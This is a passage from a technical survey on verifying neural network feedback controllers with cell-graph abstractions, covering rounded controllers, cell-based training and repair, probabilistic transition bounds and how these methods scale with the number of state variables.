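For a loop that runs in steps, though, the two kinds of network could be combined. If N approximates the plant's response to a state and a command, feeding it the output of the controller π gives a single ReLU network that maps the current state to the next. Its linear regions could serve as cells, with each exact image enlarged by N's proven error bound, and refinement could split cells that are too large. Composing the networks would multiply the number of regions, and someone would first have to certify N for every combination of state and command. Certification was already the slowest step for Abate and colleagues,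 whose models all had few state variables.

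## Controllers designed to suit the cells

The methods described so far take the controller as given and look for cells that suit it. An engineer can also fix the cells first and build a controller that issues the same command everywhere in a cell, which makes it piecewise constant. To find out what the controller does in a cell, a program then runs the network once, on any state in the cell, and needs no tool to bound its output. The network can have any size and any type of layer. If the command in cell c is a_c, the program has to enclose

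Post(c) = {f(x, a_c, d) : x in c, d in D},

which involves only the plant.

Any network becomes piecewise constant if the controller rounds the state before the network receives it. In the first scalar example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with cells of width 1, suppose the network always receives the midpoint of the current cell. For every state in [1, 2], it receives 1.5 and outputs −1.2, so the cell's image is exactly [0, 1.2]. Bounding the original network and the plant separately gave [−0.4, 1.6].

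Rounding also changes the loop itself. The original controller pushes harder at 2 than at 1, which squeezes [1, 2] into [0.4, 0.8]. The rounded controller pushes equally hard at both ends, so the cell's image is wider than the cell. Near zero, the rounded controller always pushes by 0.4 in either direction. The state therefore never settles at zero, as it did under the original controller, but keeps moving within 0.4 of it. Smaller cells narrow this band in proportion.

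The proof applies only if the deployed controller does the rounding. If there is sensor error, the program must also include the commands of neighbouring cells.

### Rounding a collision-avoidance network

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran added a step that rounds the relative position, the heading and both speeds before computing the inputs to the prototype's 45 networks. Their assumptions favour the controller: the sensors are perfect, the protected aircraft turns as soon as it receives a command, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

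Their search runs backward from collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

1. Divide the collision states into pieces by position, heading, speeds and latest command. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the motion is linear, so a single matrix gives this set.
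3. List the rounded states that the set touches and run the network on each. Keep only the parts of the set where the network issues the command in question.
4. Repeat from those parts until none are left, or until one lies more than 60,760 feet from the other aircraft, where encounters begin.

The search cuts sets along cell boundaries but never enlarges them to whole cells. This avoids multi-step error but loses the finite graph, so the search could in principle run forever, although Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

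The first attempt allowed the protected aircraft any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the search found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the protected aircraft is already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turns it back into that path. In another, the command changes from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft wraps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the network's input is the cause.

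Random testing would have struggled to find some of these cases. In 150 million simulated encounters with no vertical separation, about 11 in a million ended in a collision, and in those collisions the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one simulation in 21 million ended in a collision.

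The search proved the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It does not prove the original networks safe at those speeds. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, although Bak and Tran note that standard methods could cover the time in between.

Bak and Tran's method was much faster than Julian and Kochenderfer's. The earlier method's 74-million-cell graph for HorizontalCAS took 227 CPU-hours, mostly spent on bounding the networks. At the same fixed aircraft speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, using about two CPU-hours. However, the earlier method can account for sensor error and slow pilots, which the newer one does not.

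### Training on cells

Training can also use the cells from the start. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues gave the network the lower and upper bounds of the current cell as input instead of the exact state. Their program trains the network, builds the cell graph and checks the required properties. If a property fails, the program splits the cells where it fails and resumes training on the finer grid.

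Unlike refinement for a fixed controller, which changes only the graph, this loop also changes the controller. It therefore does not check whether a failure is real or spurious, since more training on smaller cells may remove either kind. To limit the number of cells, it splits them only along the variables that appear in the failed property.

The program verified all 16 combinations of network and property that Jin and colleagues tried, on six standard control problems. Some of the properties have no time limit, such as keeping a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright. The properties for cart-pole and for a cart on a spring cover a fixed number of steps. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and checked them with Verisig 2.0, an established closed-loop verifier. It proved eight of the 16 properties, but it could not handle six of the others at all, so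 comparing the totals reveals little about which networks are safer.

On the mountain car, increasing the layer width from 16 to 200 neurons raised the checking time from 27 to 29 seconds for the network trained on cells, and from 46 to 3,709 seconds for the ordinary one.

The program bounds the plant with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which could make the method unsound because the optimiser may stop before reaching the true maximum. For positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, a worked example in the paper gives 0.0165 as the highest next velocity, but the stated equation gives 0.0189 at the corner state (0.2, 0.02). A graph built from a bound that is too small could lack a real edge. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding would avoid the problem.

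*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the grid fixed and moves the rounding into the network, as an extra first layer whose weights never change, so standard training algorithms work without modification. Its verification tool, BBReach, cuts a box of states along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each part, and propagates the parts through the plant. It merges neighbouring boxes after each step to stop their number growing rapidly. Like Bak and Tran's search, it does not restart from whole cells.

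The tests covered seven tasks with two to six state variables, and four networks for each task. BBReach proved in all 28 cases that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. Polar, a tool that approximates the network with polynomials, did so in 24 cases with ordinary networks of the same design. Verisig 2.0 did so in 11, but it does not support ReLU, which half the networks used.

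For a cruise controller with four layers of 100 neurons, BBReach took 15 seconds on one processor core, while Polar took 677 and Verisig 2,617. Polar was faster on some small networks, taking 3 seconds on one problem where BBReach needed 43. BBReach's running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, which a smaller network does not reduce. All of these proofs cover a limited time.

### Finding the safe controllers first

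In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) built the graph before training any network. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the command is u = Kx + b. Sun and Shoukry divided the permitted values of K and b into finitely many sets. For each cell and each set, they computed which cells the system could enter next under any controller from that set.

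In the scalar example, suppose the controller has the form u = −kx on the cell [1, 2], and states beyond 2 are unsafe.

| Range of k | Computed image of [1, 2] | Allowed there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | [0.8, 2.4] | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | [0.4, 1.6] | yes |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | [0, 0.8] | yes |

A backward search then keeps a cell only if at least one set of controllers leads only to safe cells that are also kept. Sun and Shoukry prove that any controller that uses only allowed sets is safe for all time from every remaining cell. Their graph has no outside cell, so the proof assumes that the plant cannot leave the gridded region.

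Training then produces a small network for each cell, or for a group of cells that share an allowed set. The program adjusts the weights of the last layer until every linear region that touches the cell uses values of K and b from that set, while changing the network's output as little as possible. The last layer has no ReLU, so adjusting it does not move the borders between the regions. Finally, fixed layers join the small networks into one.

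Unlike piecewise-constant controllers, these can still respond to small changes within a cell, but they require a larger graph. With three state variables and one command, K and b together contain four numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten gives 10,000 sets to analyse in every cell. The guarantee also covers only safety. The graph can be used to find sets that might lead to the goal, but someone has to verify separately that the trained network gets there. Sun and Shoukry tested the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle.

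### Repairing individual cells

When a check fails, a piecewise-constant controller is easy to repair, because the command in one cell can be changed without affecting the commands in other cells. Kresse and colleagues based their repair method, ReachECO, on this property. Finding the right cell is difficult because the mistake may come several steps before the collision. For example, a car close to an obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop.

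The controllers are Boolean circuits trained by gradient descent. Each circuit compares every reading with a list of thresholds, which define the cells. The resulting bits pass through two layers of small lookup tables, each of which stores an output bit for each of the 64 combinations of six input bits. The number of ones output by the last layer determines the command.

ReachECO alternates between checking and repairing.

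1. Propagate boxes of states forward, cutting them at cell boundaries so that each box has one command. Stop and start a repair if the motion from a box touches the unsafe set, or if its next states touch states already known to be lost.
2. Look for another command that is safe in the failing box. If there is none, go back to the box it came from and look for a command that leaves a safe choice in every box that follows. Keep going back one step at a time, looking one step further ahead each time.
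3. When every failure has at least one remedy, use a constraint solver to choose a single command per cell that satisfies them all. If the remedies conflict, go back further.
4. Resume the forward check from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

A box is lost if every available command leads only to states that are already lost. This is the stricter deletion rule of the backward search. Recording lost boxes keeps the program from exploring the same dead ends again, which cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29 on a smaller version of the cruise-control problem.

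The controller is certified for all time once the reachable set stops growing, which here means that the boxes at one step lie entirely inside those of the step before. Each change is made with a patch, a piece of circuitry that detects the cell from the threshold bits and adds a stored correction to the output, leaving the controller's behaviour in all other cells unchanged.

Kresse and colleagues prove that every certificate is correct, given sound bounds on the plant. They also prove that the procedure ends, because each repair rules out the controller that failed, and a finite grid with a finite list of commands allows only finitely many controllers. Their completeness theorem applies if the program tries every command and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. Under those conditions, ReachECO finds a controller that passes the check for the chosen number of steps if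 one exists on the same grid. Trying every command is rarely practical, so the experiments used short lists.

| Task | State variables | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time | Certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 of 5 | 153 on average | 19 s on average | for all time |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 min | until docked |
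| Car with two obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s | until the goal |

Before repair, the five cruise controllers crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs. When the cars are less than 100 metres apart and approaching each other, the certificates cover about 96 percent of the states from which braking can still prevent a crash. In the runs in the table, the program's only information about safety was that a gap of zero is unsafe, and full braking was the only alternative command. The brakes in this model can slow a car at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, so the results do not carry over to real cars.

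Given the exact set of lost states, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the command in 8 percent of states. Retraining the controllers with the same information took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97 percent.

The docking spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region than the 2025 competition did, and their analysis ran for more than 850 steps. The first controller was safe in every simulation but needed changes in five cells, and the second needed none. The third broke the limit in 24 percent of simulated runs. Its patch changes the controller's behaviour in about one cell in 200,000, but the hardware for it takes about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the 6,900 in the original circuit.

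### What rounding costs

Bak and Tran write that rounding usually makes a controller slightly worse, but they did not measure by how much. The best evidence comes from controllers trained on cells. Jin and colleagues compared ten pairs of networks by average reward, the score that training is meant to maximise. The networks trained on cells did better in four pairs, equally well in four and worse in two. The two worse results were on the same problem, where the networks trained on cells scored −29 against −26 and −27 against −24. On that problem, however, only the ordinary networks ever missed the target region in simulation. Tian and colleagues also found similar rewards with and without the rounding layer.

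The cells offer some protection against noise, because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same cell as the true state. When Jin and colleagues added small random errors to the readings, rewards fell more slowly for the networks trained on cells.

In docking, Boolean circuits scored between 2.99 and 3.07 before repair, compared with 3.10 for an ordinary network, a gap within the variation between runs. In cruise control, they averaged 2,434, well below the 3,254 of a ReLU network. The two kinds of controller were trained with different software, so rounding may not be the cause of the lower score. Repair raised the circuits' average to 3,861, mainly by preventing crashes, which carry a heavy penalty.

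All of these comparisons use at most six state variables, and the researchers chose cells small enough for good control. Smaller cells slow verification, and Tian and colleagues found that a very fine grid could slow it considerably. According to Kresse and colleagues, Tian and others later gave each cell an affine formula instead of a constant command, which makes larger cells workable. In the scalar example, the formula u = −0.8x would let the state settle at zero again. A program could still compute the image exactly by substituting the formula into the plant's equation.

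## Random disturbances and transitions estimated from data

The graphs described so far allow for every disturbance in the set D, however unlikely. This works when D is bounded, but engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which gives arbitrarily large values some chance of occurring. A single gust could then carry the system from any cell to any other, so every cell would have an edge to an unsafe cell and the search would be inconclusive for every controller.

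For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.4x is safe on [−2, 2] without noise. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, then from x = 2, the worst safe state, the noise has to exceed six standard deviations to push the next state past 2. That happens about once in a billion steps, but an ordinary edge has no probability attached, so this transition looks the same in the graph as any other.

Katz, Julian and colleagues point out that bounded disturbances can cause the same problem. As the analyst allows pilots a wider range of accelerations, some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, even if real pilots would almost never follow it.

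### Edges with probabilities

The remedy is to give each edge a lower and an upper bound on its probability. For cells c and c′, these satisfy

p_low(c, c′) ≤ P(x⁺ is in c′ | x) ≤ p_high(c, c′) for every state x in c.

Each transition from c to c′ needs a lower and an upper bound on its probability, because different states in c may have different chances of moving to c′. A graph with such bounds is an interval Markov chain. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) describes an imaginary adversary who picks the actual probabilities within these intervals, provided that those leaving each cell add up to 1. The adversary's worst choice gives an upper bound on the risk.

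Let V_k(c) be an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell from c within k steps. It is always 1 if c is unsafe. For safe cells, V₀(c) = 0 and

V_{k+1}(c) = max Σ q(c′)·V_k(c′),

where the sum runs over all cells c′ and the maximum over all permitted choices of the probabilities q. To find the maximum, the program gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose a cell has three successors with risks of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, upper bounds of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and lower bounds of zero. The worst choice is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.25.

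The ordinary cell graph is the special case in which every edge has the interval [0, 1]. V_k(c) is then 1 if a path of at most k edges leads from c to an unsafe cell, and 0 otherwise.

In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) compare this approach with barrier functions, which bound the risk with a single formula over the whole state space. They prove that the cell-based bounds converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. The usual barrier functions have no such guarantee, but they generally take less computation.

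### Small risks over unlimited time

Consider a graph with one safe cell and one unsafe cell. At each step, the system moves from the safe cell to the unsafe one with probability p, independently of what happened before. The probability that it has failed by step t is

1 − (1 − p)^t,

which tends to 1 for any p above zero. If p is 0.001, failure becomes more likely than not after 693 steps, and the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

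With intervals, failure is certain only if the lower bound on p is above zero. If the interval is [0, 0.001], the computed risk still tends to 1 because the adversary can choose 0.001 at every step, even though the true risk may be zero.

A system that is certain to fail may also take a very long time to do so. The noisy loop above will eventually leave [−2, 2], but its state is close to zero nearly all the time. At ten steps a second, it would take tens of billions of years on average to leave. For a system like this, a bound on the risk over a fixed period is more useful. Even if every step carried the worst-case risk of one in a billion, the risk over an hour would be below 1 in 25,000.

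The risk of ever failing stays below 1 only if the graph has a closed safe subgraph, which the system cannot leave once it enters. Suppose that at each step the system has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a 10 percent chance of entering such a subgraph, and otherwise stays where it is. Its risk of ever failing is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, prove that a system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if the safe set contains an absorbing set, which is a set the system stays in with probability 1 once inside. The result assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. If the safe set contains no absorbing set, there are a number of steps m and a bound ρ < 1 such that, from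 any starting state, the chance of still being safe after m steps is at most ρ. After n steps the chance is at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋, which tends to zero.

*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the result to systems whose controller is still to be chosen, so retraining the network cannot avoid it. A barrier function cannot avoid it either. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses a barrier function that is at least 1 on unsafe states and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Its initial value is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so if failure is certain, that value must be at least 1.

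Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, connect probabilistic safety to worst-case proofs. They assume that the disturbance set D is closed and bounded, and that disturbances near every point of D have some chance of occurring. Then the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a set that is invariant under every disturbance in D. Unlimited-time guarantees therefore depend on the same kind of invariant set whether or not the analysis uses probabilities, though probabilities help with starting states outside that set.

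These guarantees are sensitive to tiny errors in the model. Tkachev and Abate consider a system that can stay safe forever, then change it so that at each step, with probability δ, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that includes some unsafe states. For any δ > 0, the probability of staying safe forever is then zero from every starting state. Replacing Gaussian noise with noise cut off at six standard deviations barely changes the risk over an hour, but may change the risk over unlimited time from 1 to 0.

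### Collision risk for aircraft

Katz, Julian and colleagues applied probabilities to VerticalCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend. In their model, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or doesn't accelerate, with equal probability, and any acceleration is an eighth of gravity. A pilot told to climb responds a second late, then accelerates upwards at a third of gravity 50 percent of the time, upwards at half of gravity 30 percent of the time, and downwards 20 percent of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer's worst-case proof for the same system failed when they allowed accelerations of half of gravity, even with the other aircraft in level flight.

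Because each action has only a few possible outcomes, the calculation does not need intervals. For each outcome i, the program computes an image of the cell and assigns the outcome's whole probability p_i to the most dangerous cell that this image touches. It then takes the worst action the network could choose in the cell:

V(c) = max over actions a of Σ p_i · max {V(c′) : c′ touches the image of c under a and i}.

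The team tried several rules for splitting cells on a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest bound on the risk of a near-collision 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Time | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's action changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1 |
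| Also where the risks of possible next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the risks of possible actions differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Most of the improvement in the bound came from splitting cells whose successors had very different risks. Tracing the network's decisions accurately did not produce a useful bound on its own. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

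The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound was 4.7 percent when both aircraft started in level flight and 6.1 percent in the worst case, where both were descending quickly and the other aircraft was about 660 feet below. In level flight, simulations with the same model gave only slightly lower risks, so the pilot model accounts for most of the 4.7 percent.

The pilot model uses a pessimistic rate of pilot error, but it draws a new acceleration every second, so errors tend to cancel out. Under this model, a pilot has a 1 in 3,000 chance of accelerating the wrong way throughout any given five-second period, though a real pilot who has misread the display could easily do so. The bound also covers only the 40-second countdown.

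### A transition graph for Gaussian noise

*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles Gaussian noise, which has infinitely many outcomes. The plant is linear apart from the noise, and each edge has only an upper bound on its probability. To test whether q is an upper bound for the edge from c to c′, a solver looks for a state in c from which the next state falls in c′ with probability at least q. If there is none, the bound is valid. A binary search over q finds the smallest bound the solver can prove.

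The exact probability of landing in a flat-sided cell is hard to encode in such a query, so the solver instead uses the probability of landing on the correct side of each face. The smallest of these is an upper bound on the true probability, because a state inside the cell is on the correct side of every face.

The simplest way to combine the bounds is to multiply each by its successor's risk and add the results. In the example with three successors, this gives 0.30 instead of 0.25, because the upper bounds add to 1.5. Sun and colleagues therefore stop adding once the total probability reaches 1. They also merge some successors that are far apart. If no single state in c is likely to reach both, the bound for the merged node can be close to the larger of the two bounds instead of their sum.

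They tested the method on a simulated robot that steers using a laser range sensor and a network of 32 neurons. Over 3, 6 and 9 steps, the bounds were tighter than those of an older method on the same coarse cells. About 10,000 simulated runs from one cell gave a risk below the bounds, but the gap widened as the horizon grew. As published, the recursion bounds the chance of being in an unsafe position at exactly step k, so it can miss a robot that passes through a wall before then. Resetting the risk of unsafe cells to 1 at every step would fix this.

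Randomness can also come from the controller. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds a controller's risk over a fixed number of steps. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to networks that choose their actions at random. The probability intervals then come from the network. For example, its probability of braking might range from 0.6 to 0.8 across a cell.

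### Edges estimated from samples

If nobody has equations for the plant, a program can build the graph from recorded or simulated trajectories, but the graph can miss moves that are possible and did not occur in the sample. Suppose 10,000 random steps from a cell never lead to a particular unsafe cell. With 99.9999 percent confidence, the chance of that move is below 0.0014, but it may not be zero. That chance is an average over the sampled states. A bound for every state in the cell requires an assumption about how quickly the plant's behaviour changes from one state to another.

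Such a guarantee bounds the risk that a future run fails. The sample may be so unrepresentative that this bound is wrong, and the confidence is 1 minus the probability of that happening.

Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, verified a battery charger using samples from a detailed physical simulator, because the simulator's equations were too complicated to analyse directly. A network sets the charging current every 15 seconds. It has to bring the battery to 90 percent charge within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C. The starting voltage and temperature, the battery's age and its manufacturing quality vary at random.

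At each step, the battery's output is a label that records which of 20 bands its charge is in and whether its voltage and temperature are within their limits. Each node of their graph is a sequence of six consecutive labels that occurred in some simulated run. An edge leads from one node to another if the last five labels of the first node match the first five labels of the second.

An example in the paper shows why remembering past labels helps. A state between 0 and 1 halves at every step, and its label is "high" above 1/4 and "low" otherwise. No run has more than two "high" labels in a row. If each node is a sequence of two labels, the node "high, high" has an edge to itself, so the graph contains a path that stays high forever. Using sequences of three labels removes this spurious path without splitting any cell, because "high, high, high" never occurs.

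The first charging network failed the check across the whole range of starting conditions, so Coppola and colleagues divided that range into eight regions and trained a separate network for each. In 100,000 simulated runs, this controller produced 166 different sequences, and 13 of the runs together contained all of them. Since so few runs were needed, a new run is unlikely to contain a sequence not already seen. They conclude, with 99.9999 percent confidence, that a new run meets the requirements with probability at least 99.956 percent.

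The graph is not needed for that conclusion. If all 100,000 runs met the requirements, as the paper's result implies, a standard calculation gives 99.986 percent at the same confidence. The advantage of a graph is that the analyst can check other properties without new samples. For example, Coppola and colleagues report that every path reaches 70 percent charge within 197 steps. But a path that long through 166 nodes must visit some node twice, and it could repeat that loop forever. The graph as defined therefore cannot provide this time limit.

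The guarantee applies to simulated batteries with the same mix of starting conditions as the sample. It allows about 4 failures in 10,000, which could all occur in old batteries on hot days. It covers only 320 steps, which is enough for one charge.

For systems that keep running, samples alone cannot establish a closed safe subgraph, because they cannot show that the chance of leaving it is exactly zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the plant's equations and the set D are known, and using samples only to learn how likely the disturbances are. They compute an invariant set for all disturbances in D, then use the samples to find other states from which the system probably reaches it. If the search adjusts m parameters, a confidence of 1 − δ requires at least

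(2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. The system then reaches the invariant set safely within K steps, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. With 20 parameters, ε = 0.001 and K = 10, about 68,000 samples are enough for a 99 percent chance of permanent safety at 99.9999 percent confidence.

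## How the number of state variables limits the method

Every extra state variable multiplies the size of the cell graph. Dividing each variable into 128 intervals, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, gives 128^n cells for n variables. The number of edges grows even faster, because the number of edges per cell also increases with n. An image that is k cells wide along each axis usually touches k + 1 cells along that axis, so it touches (k + 1)^n cells in all. Even an image much smaller than a cell touches 2^n cells if it contains a point where the corners of cells meet, so with six variables a single cell can have 64 outgoing edges.

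The table below assumes images two cells wide and one network query per cell. Each query takes 0.02 seconds, the average in the VerticalCAS study.

| State variables | Cells | Edges | Query time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 147,000 | 5.5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.1 million | 57 million | 12 hours |
| 4 | 268 million | 22 billion | 62 days |
| 6 | 4.4 trillion | 3.2 quadrillion | 2,800 years |

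Disturbances increase the computation a finer grid needs, because smaller cells do not shrink the part of the image that a disturbance adds. If disturbances affect all n state variables, halving the cell width on a fine grid multiplies the number of cells by 2^n and the number of successors of each cell by almost 2^n. Majumdar and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the transition table grows with the square of the number of cells.

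A shorter control period Δ also requires more cells, because the cell width has to shrink with it. If the plant stays safe under constant pushes of speed up to v in each variable, the jump argument guarantees a proof only if the cells are no wider than vΔ. If each variable has range R, the grid then needs at least

(R/(vΔ))^n

cells. Going from one command a second to ten, for example, raises 128 intervals per variable to 1,280. That makes 1.6 million cells with two variables and 2.7 trillion with four. Edges that span several control periods avoid this growth, but each query then has to cover several copies of the network.

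### Time and memory

Network queries are independent, so they are easy to divide among processors, and each gets easier to solve as cells shrink. In Julian and Kochenderfer's mountain car experiment, ReluVal solved about 14,000 queries a second. At that rate, one query per cell would take five hours with four state variables and ten years with six.

The graph search takes much less time. At ten million edges a second, a program could follow all 22 billion edges of the four-variable graph in 36 minutes. Storing the edges is harder, since they would fill 87 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the images are boxes, the program can store only the first and last cell that each image touches along each axis. This takes eight bytes per cell with four variables, or 2.1 gigabytes. With six variables it takes 53 terabytes, and recording which cells the search has reached would take another 550 gigabytes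 at one bit per cell.

The backward search benefits less from this shortcut because the predecessors of a cell do not usually form a box. The program has to either store the reversed edges or go through all the images again in every round. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off across the field, where algorithms either take a long time to produce a small abstraction or quickly produce a large one.

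### The sizes that studies have reached

The grids below have at most four continuous state variables. One of the two four-variable examples comes from *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, in which Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) design controllers from samples of the plant's motion.

| Study | System | Continuous state variables | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | emergency braking | 2 | 10,000 |
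| Katz and colleagues | taxiing aircraft | 2 | 16,384 |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | mountain car | 2 | 341,523 |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS | 2, plus a countdown | 3.65 million |
| Katz, Julian and colleagues | VerticalCAS, simplified | 2, plus a countdown | 12 million |
| Reissig and colleagues | patrolling vehicle | 3 | 91,035 |
| Nazeri and colleagues | unicycle | 3 | 125,000 |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 3 | 74.1 million |
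| Nazeri and colleagues | planar robot | 4 | 810,000 |
| Kresse and colleagues | spacecraft docking | 4 | about 660 million, analysed only where reached |

Studies with more variables often use coarser grids. Nazeri and colleagues divided each variable into 500 intervals for a mountain car, 50 for the unicycle and 30 for the planar robot. The table omits the six-variable cruise-control proofs of Bacci and colleagues because they used no grid. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), discrete abstractions give strong guarantees but are hard to use in practice, partly because of combinatorial explosion.

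### Why a camera does not add dimensions

The taxiing controller receives an image of 128 pixels. Dividing the brightness of each pixel into just two ranges would give 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38. But the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's position, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that many safety properties also concern the state, not the image. When an image generator replaces the camera, the cells need to cover only the state.

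The generator's two latent variables do not need cells either. They affect the current image but do not carry over to the next step, so each query can cover their whole range at once. A variable needs its own axis only if its value carries over from one step to the next.

Individual queries take longer because they involve a larger network and a larger set of inputs. When Cai and colleagues analysed the taxiing network and plant together, each cell took about 11 seconds of computing time. With two control steps per edge, each cell took more than 14 minutes. Their three-step analysis of the transformer-based braking controller took about 22 minutes per cell on a GPU. Adding a third state variable with 100 intervals would raise the total for the braking controller from 3,609 GPU-hours to about 41 GPU-years, even if the queries became no harder.

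### Leaving out variables

The simplest remedy is to leave out variables that don't affect safety. Kresse and colleagues reduced six variables to two for cruise control. With 128 intervals per variable, that shrinks the grid from 4.4 trillion cells to 16,384.

The program can leave out a variable without losing anything if the variable doesn't affect the unsafe set, the command, or the next values of the remaining variables. Otherwise, it can treat the variable as a disturbance that may take any value in its range at every step, which is sound as long as the variable stays in that range. For example, suppose x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.1y, where y follows complicated rules but always lies between −1 and 1. A graph for x alone is still enough to prove that x stays within [−2, 2], because from any x in that interval the next value never exceeds 0.9 in size.

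The speed of a braking car could not be left out of the graph. A graph without the speed would have to let the car move at top speed at every step, so it would always contain a path to a collision.

### Using small cells only where they matter

Uneven grids are as sound as uniform ones. On the simplified VerticalCAS problem, the uneven grid of Katz, Julian and colleagues needed about a twentieth as many cells as a uniform one.

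Splitting cells along the border between provably safe and other states saves only about one dimension, because that border is usually a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. If the finest cells divide each of the n axes into 128 intervals, a flat border across the whole region passes through at least 128^(n−1) cells, which is 2.1 million with four state variables and 34 billion with six.

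A forward search can save more if the system visits only a small part of the state space, as in the docking study, but it helps little if the initial set is large or the system can reach much of the space.

### Storing each variable's transitions separately

Nazeri and colleagues keep every cell but store the transition probabilities more compactly. Their table has lower and upper bounds for each variable separately, such as bounds on the probability that the robot's next speed lies in a given interval, whereas an ordinary table has bounds for each possible next cell. Multiplying the probabilities for the individual variables gives the probability of a whole cell.

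With κ intervals for each of n variables and |A| possible actions, this reduces the number of stored bounds from 2κ^(2n)|A| to 2nκ^(n+1)|A|. For the planar robot, each combination of cell and action needs 240 numbers instead of 1.62 million. Measured memory use fell by a smaller factor, from 80 gigabytes to 3.4, because both programs leave out unnecessary entries. The ordinary version ran out of memory on an 18-gigabyte computer.

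The method assumes that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. It also needs known limits on how quickly each variable's next value can change with the state and the command. Under these assumptions, the probability bounds are correct with 95 percent confidence.

Even with the compact table, the method needs a lot of data. For the planar robot, 1,000 samples per cell and action gave a guaranteed success probability of only 50 percent, and 25,000 gave 87 percent. Taking 25,000 samples per cell and action requires about 182 billion in total. The program processed them in a little over two hours, but nobody could collect that many from a physical robot.

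Like other methods that rely on samples alone, this one cannot prove safety for all time, because the upper bound on every transition, including those that leave the grid, stays above zero. Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the answer trivial for some kinds of requirement, and they provide a test to identify those requirements.

When the plant's equations are known, an ordinary cell graph with box-shaped images gets a similar saving by storing the first and last cell along each axis. Nazeri and colleagues suggest a further saving for variables that depend on only a few others. In a neural feedback loop, this can help with the plant calculation but usually not with the network, because the network's command may depend on every variable.

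### Compressing the table with a neural network

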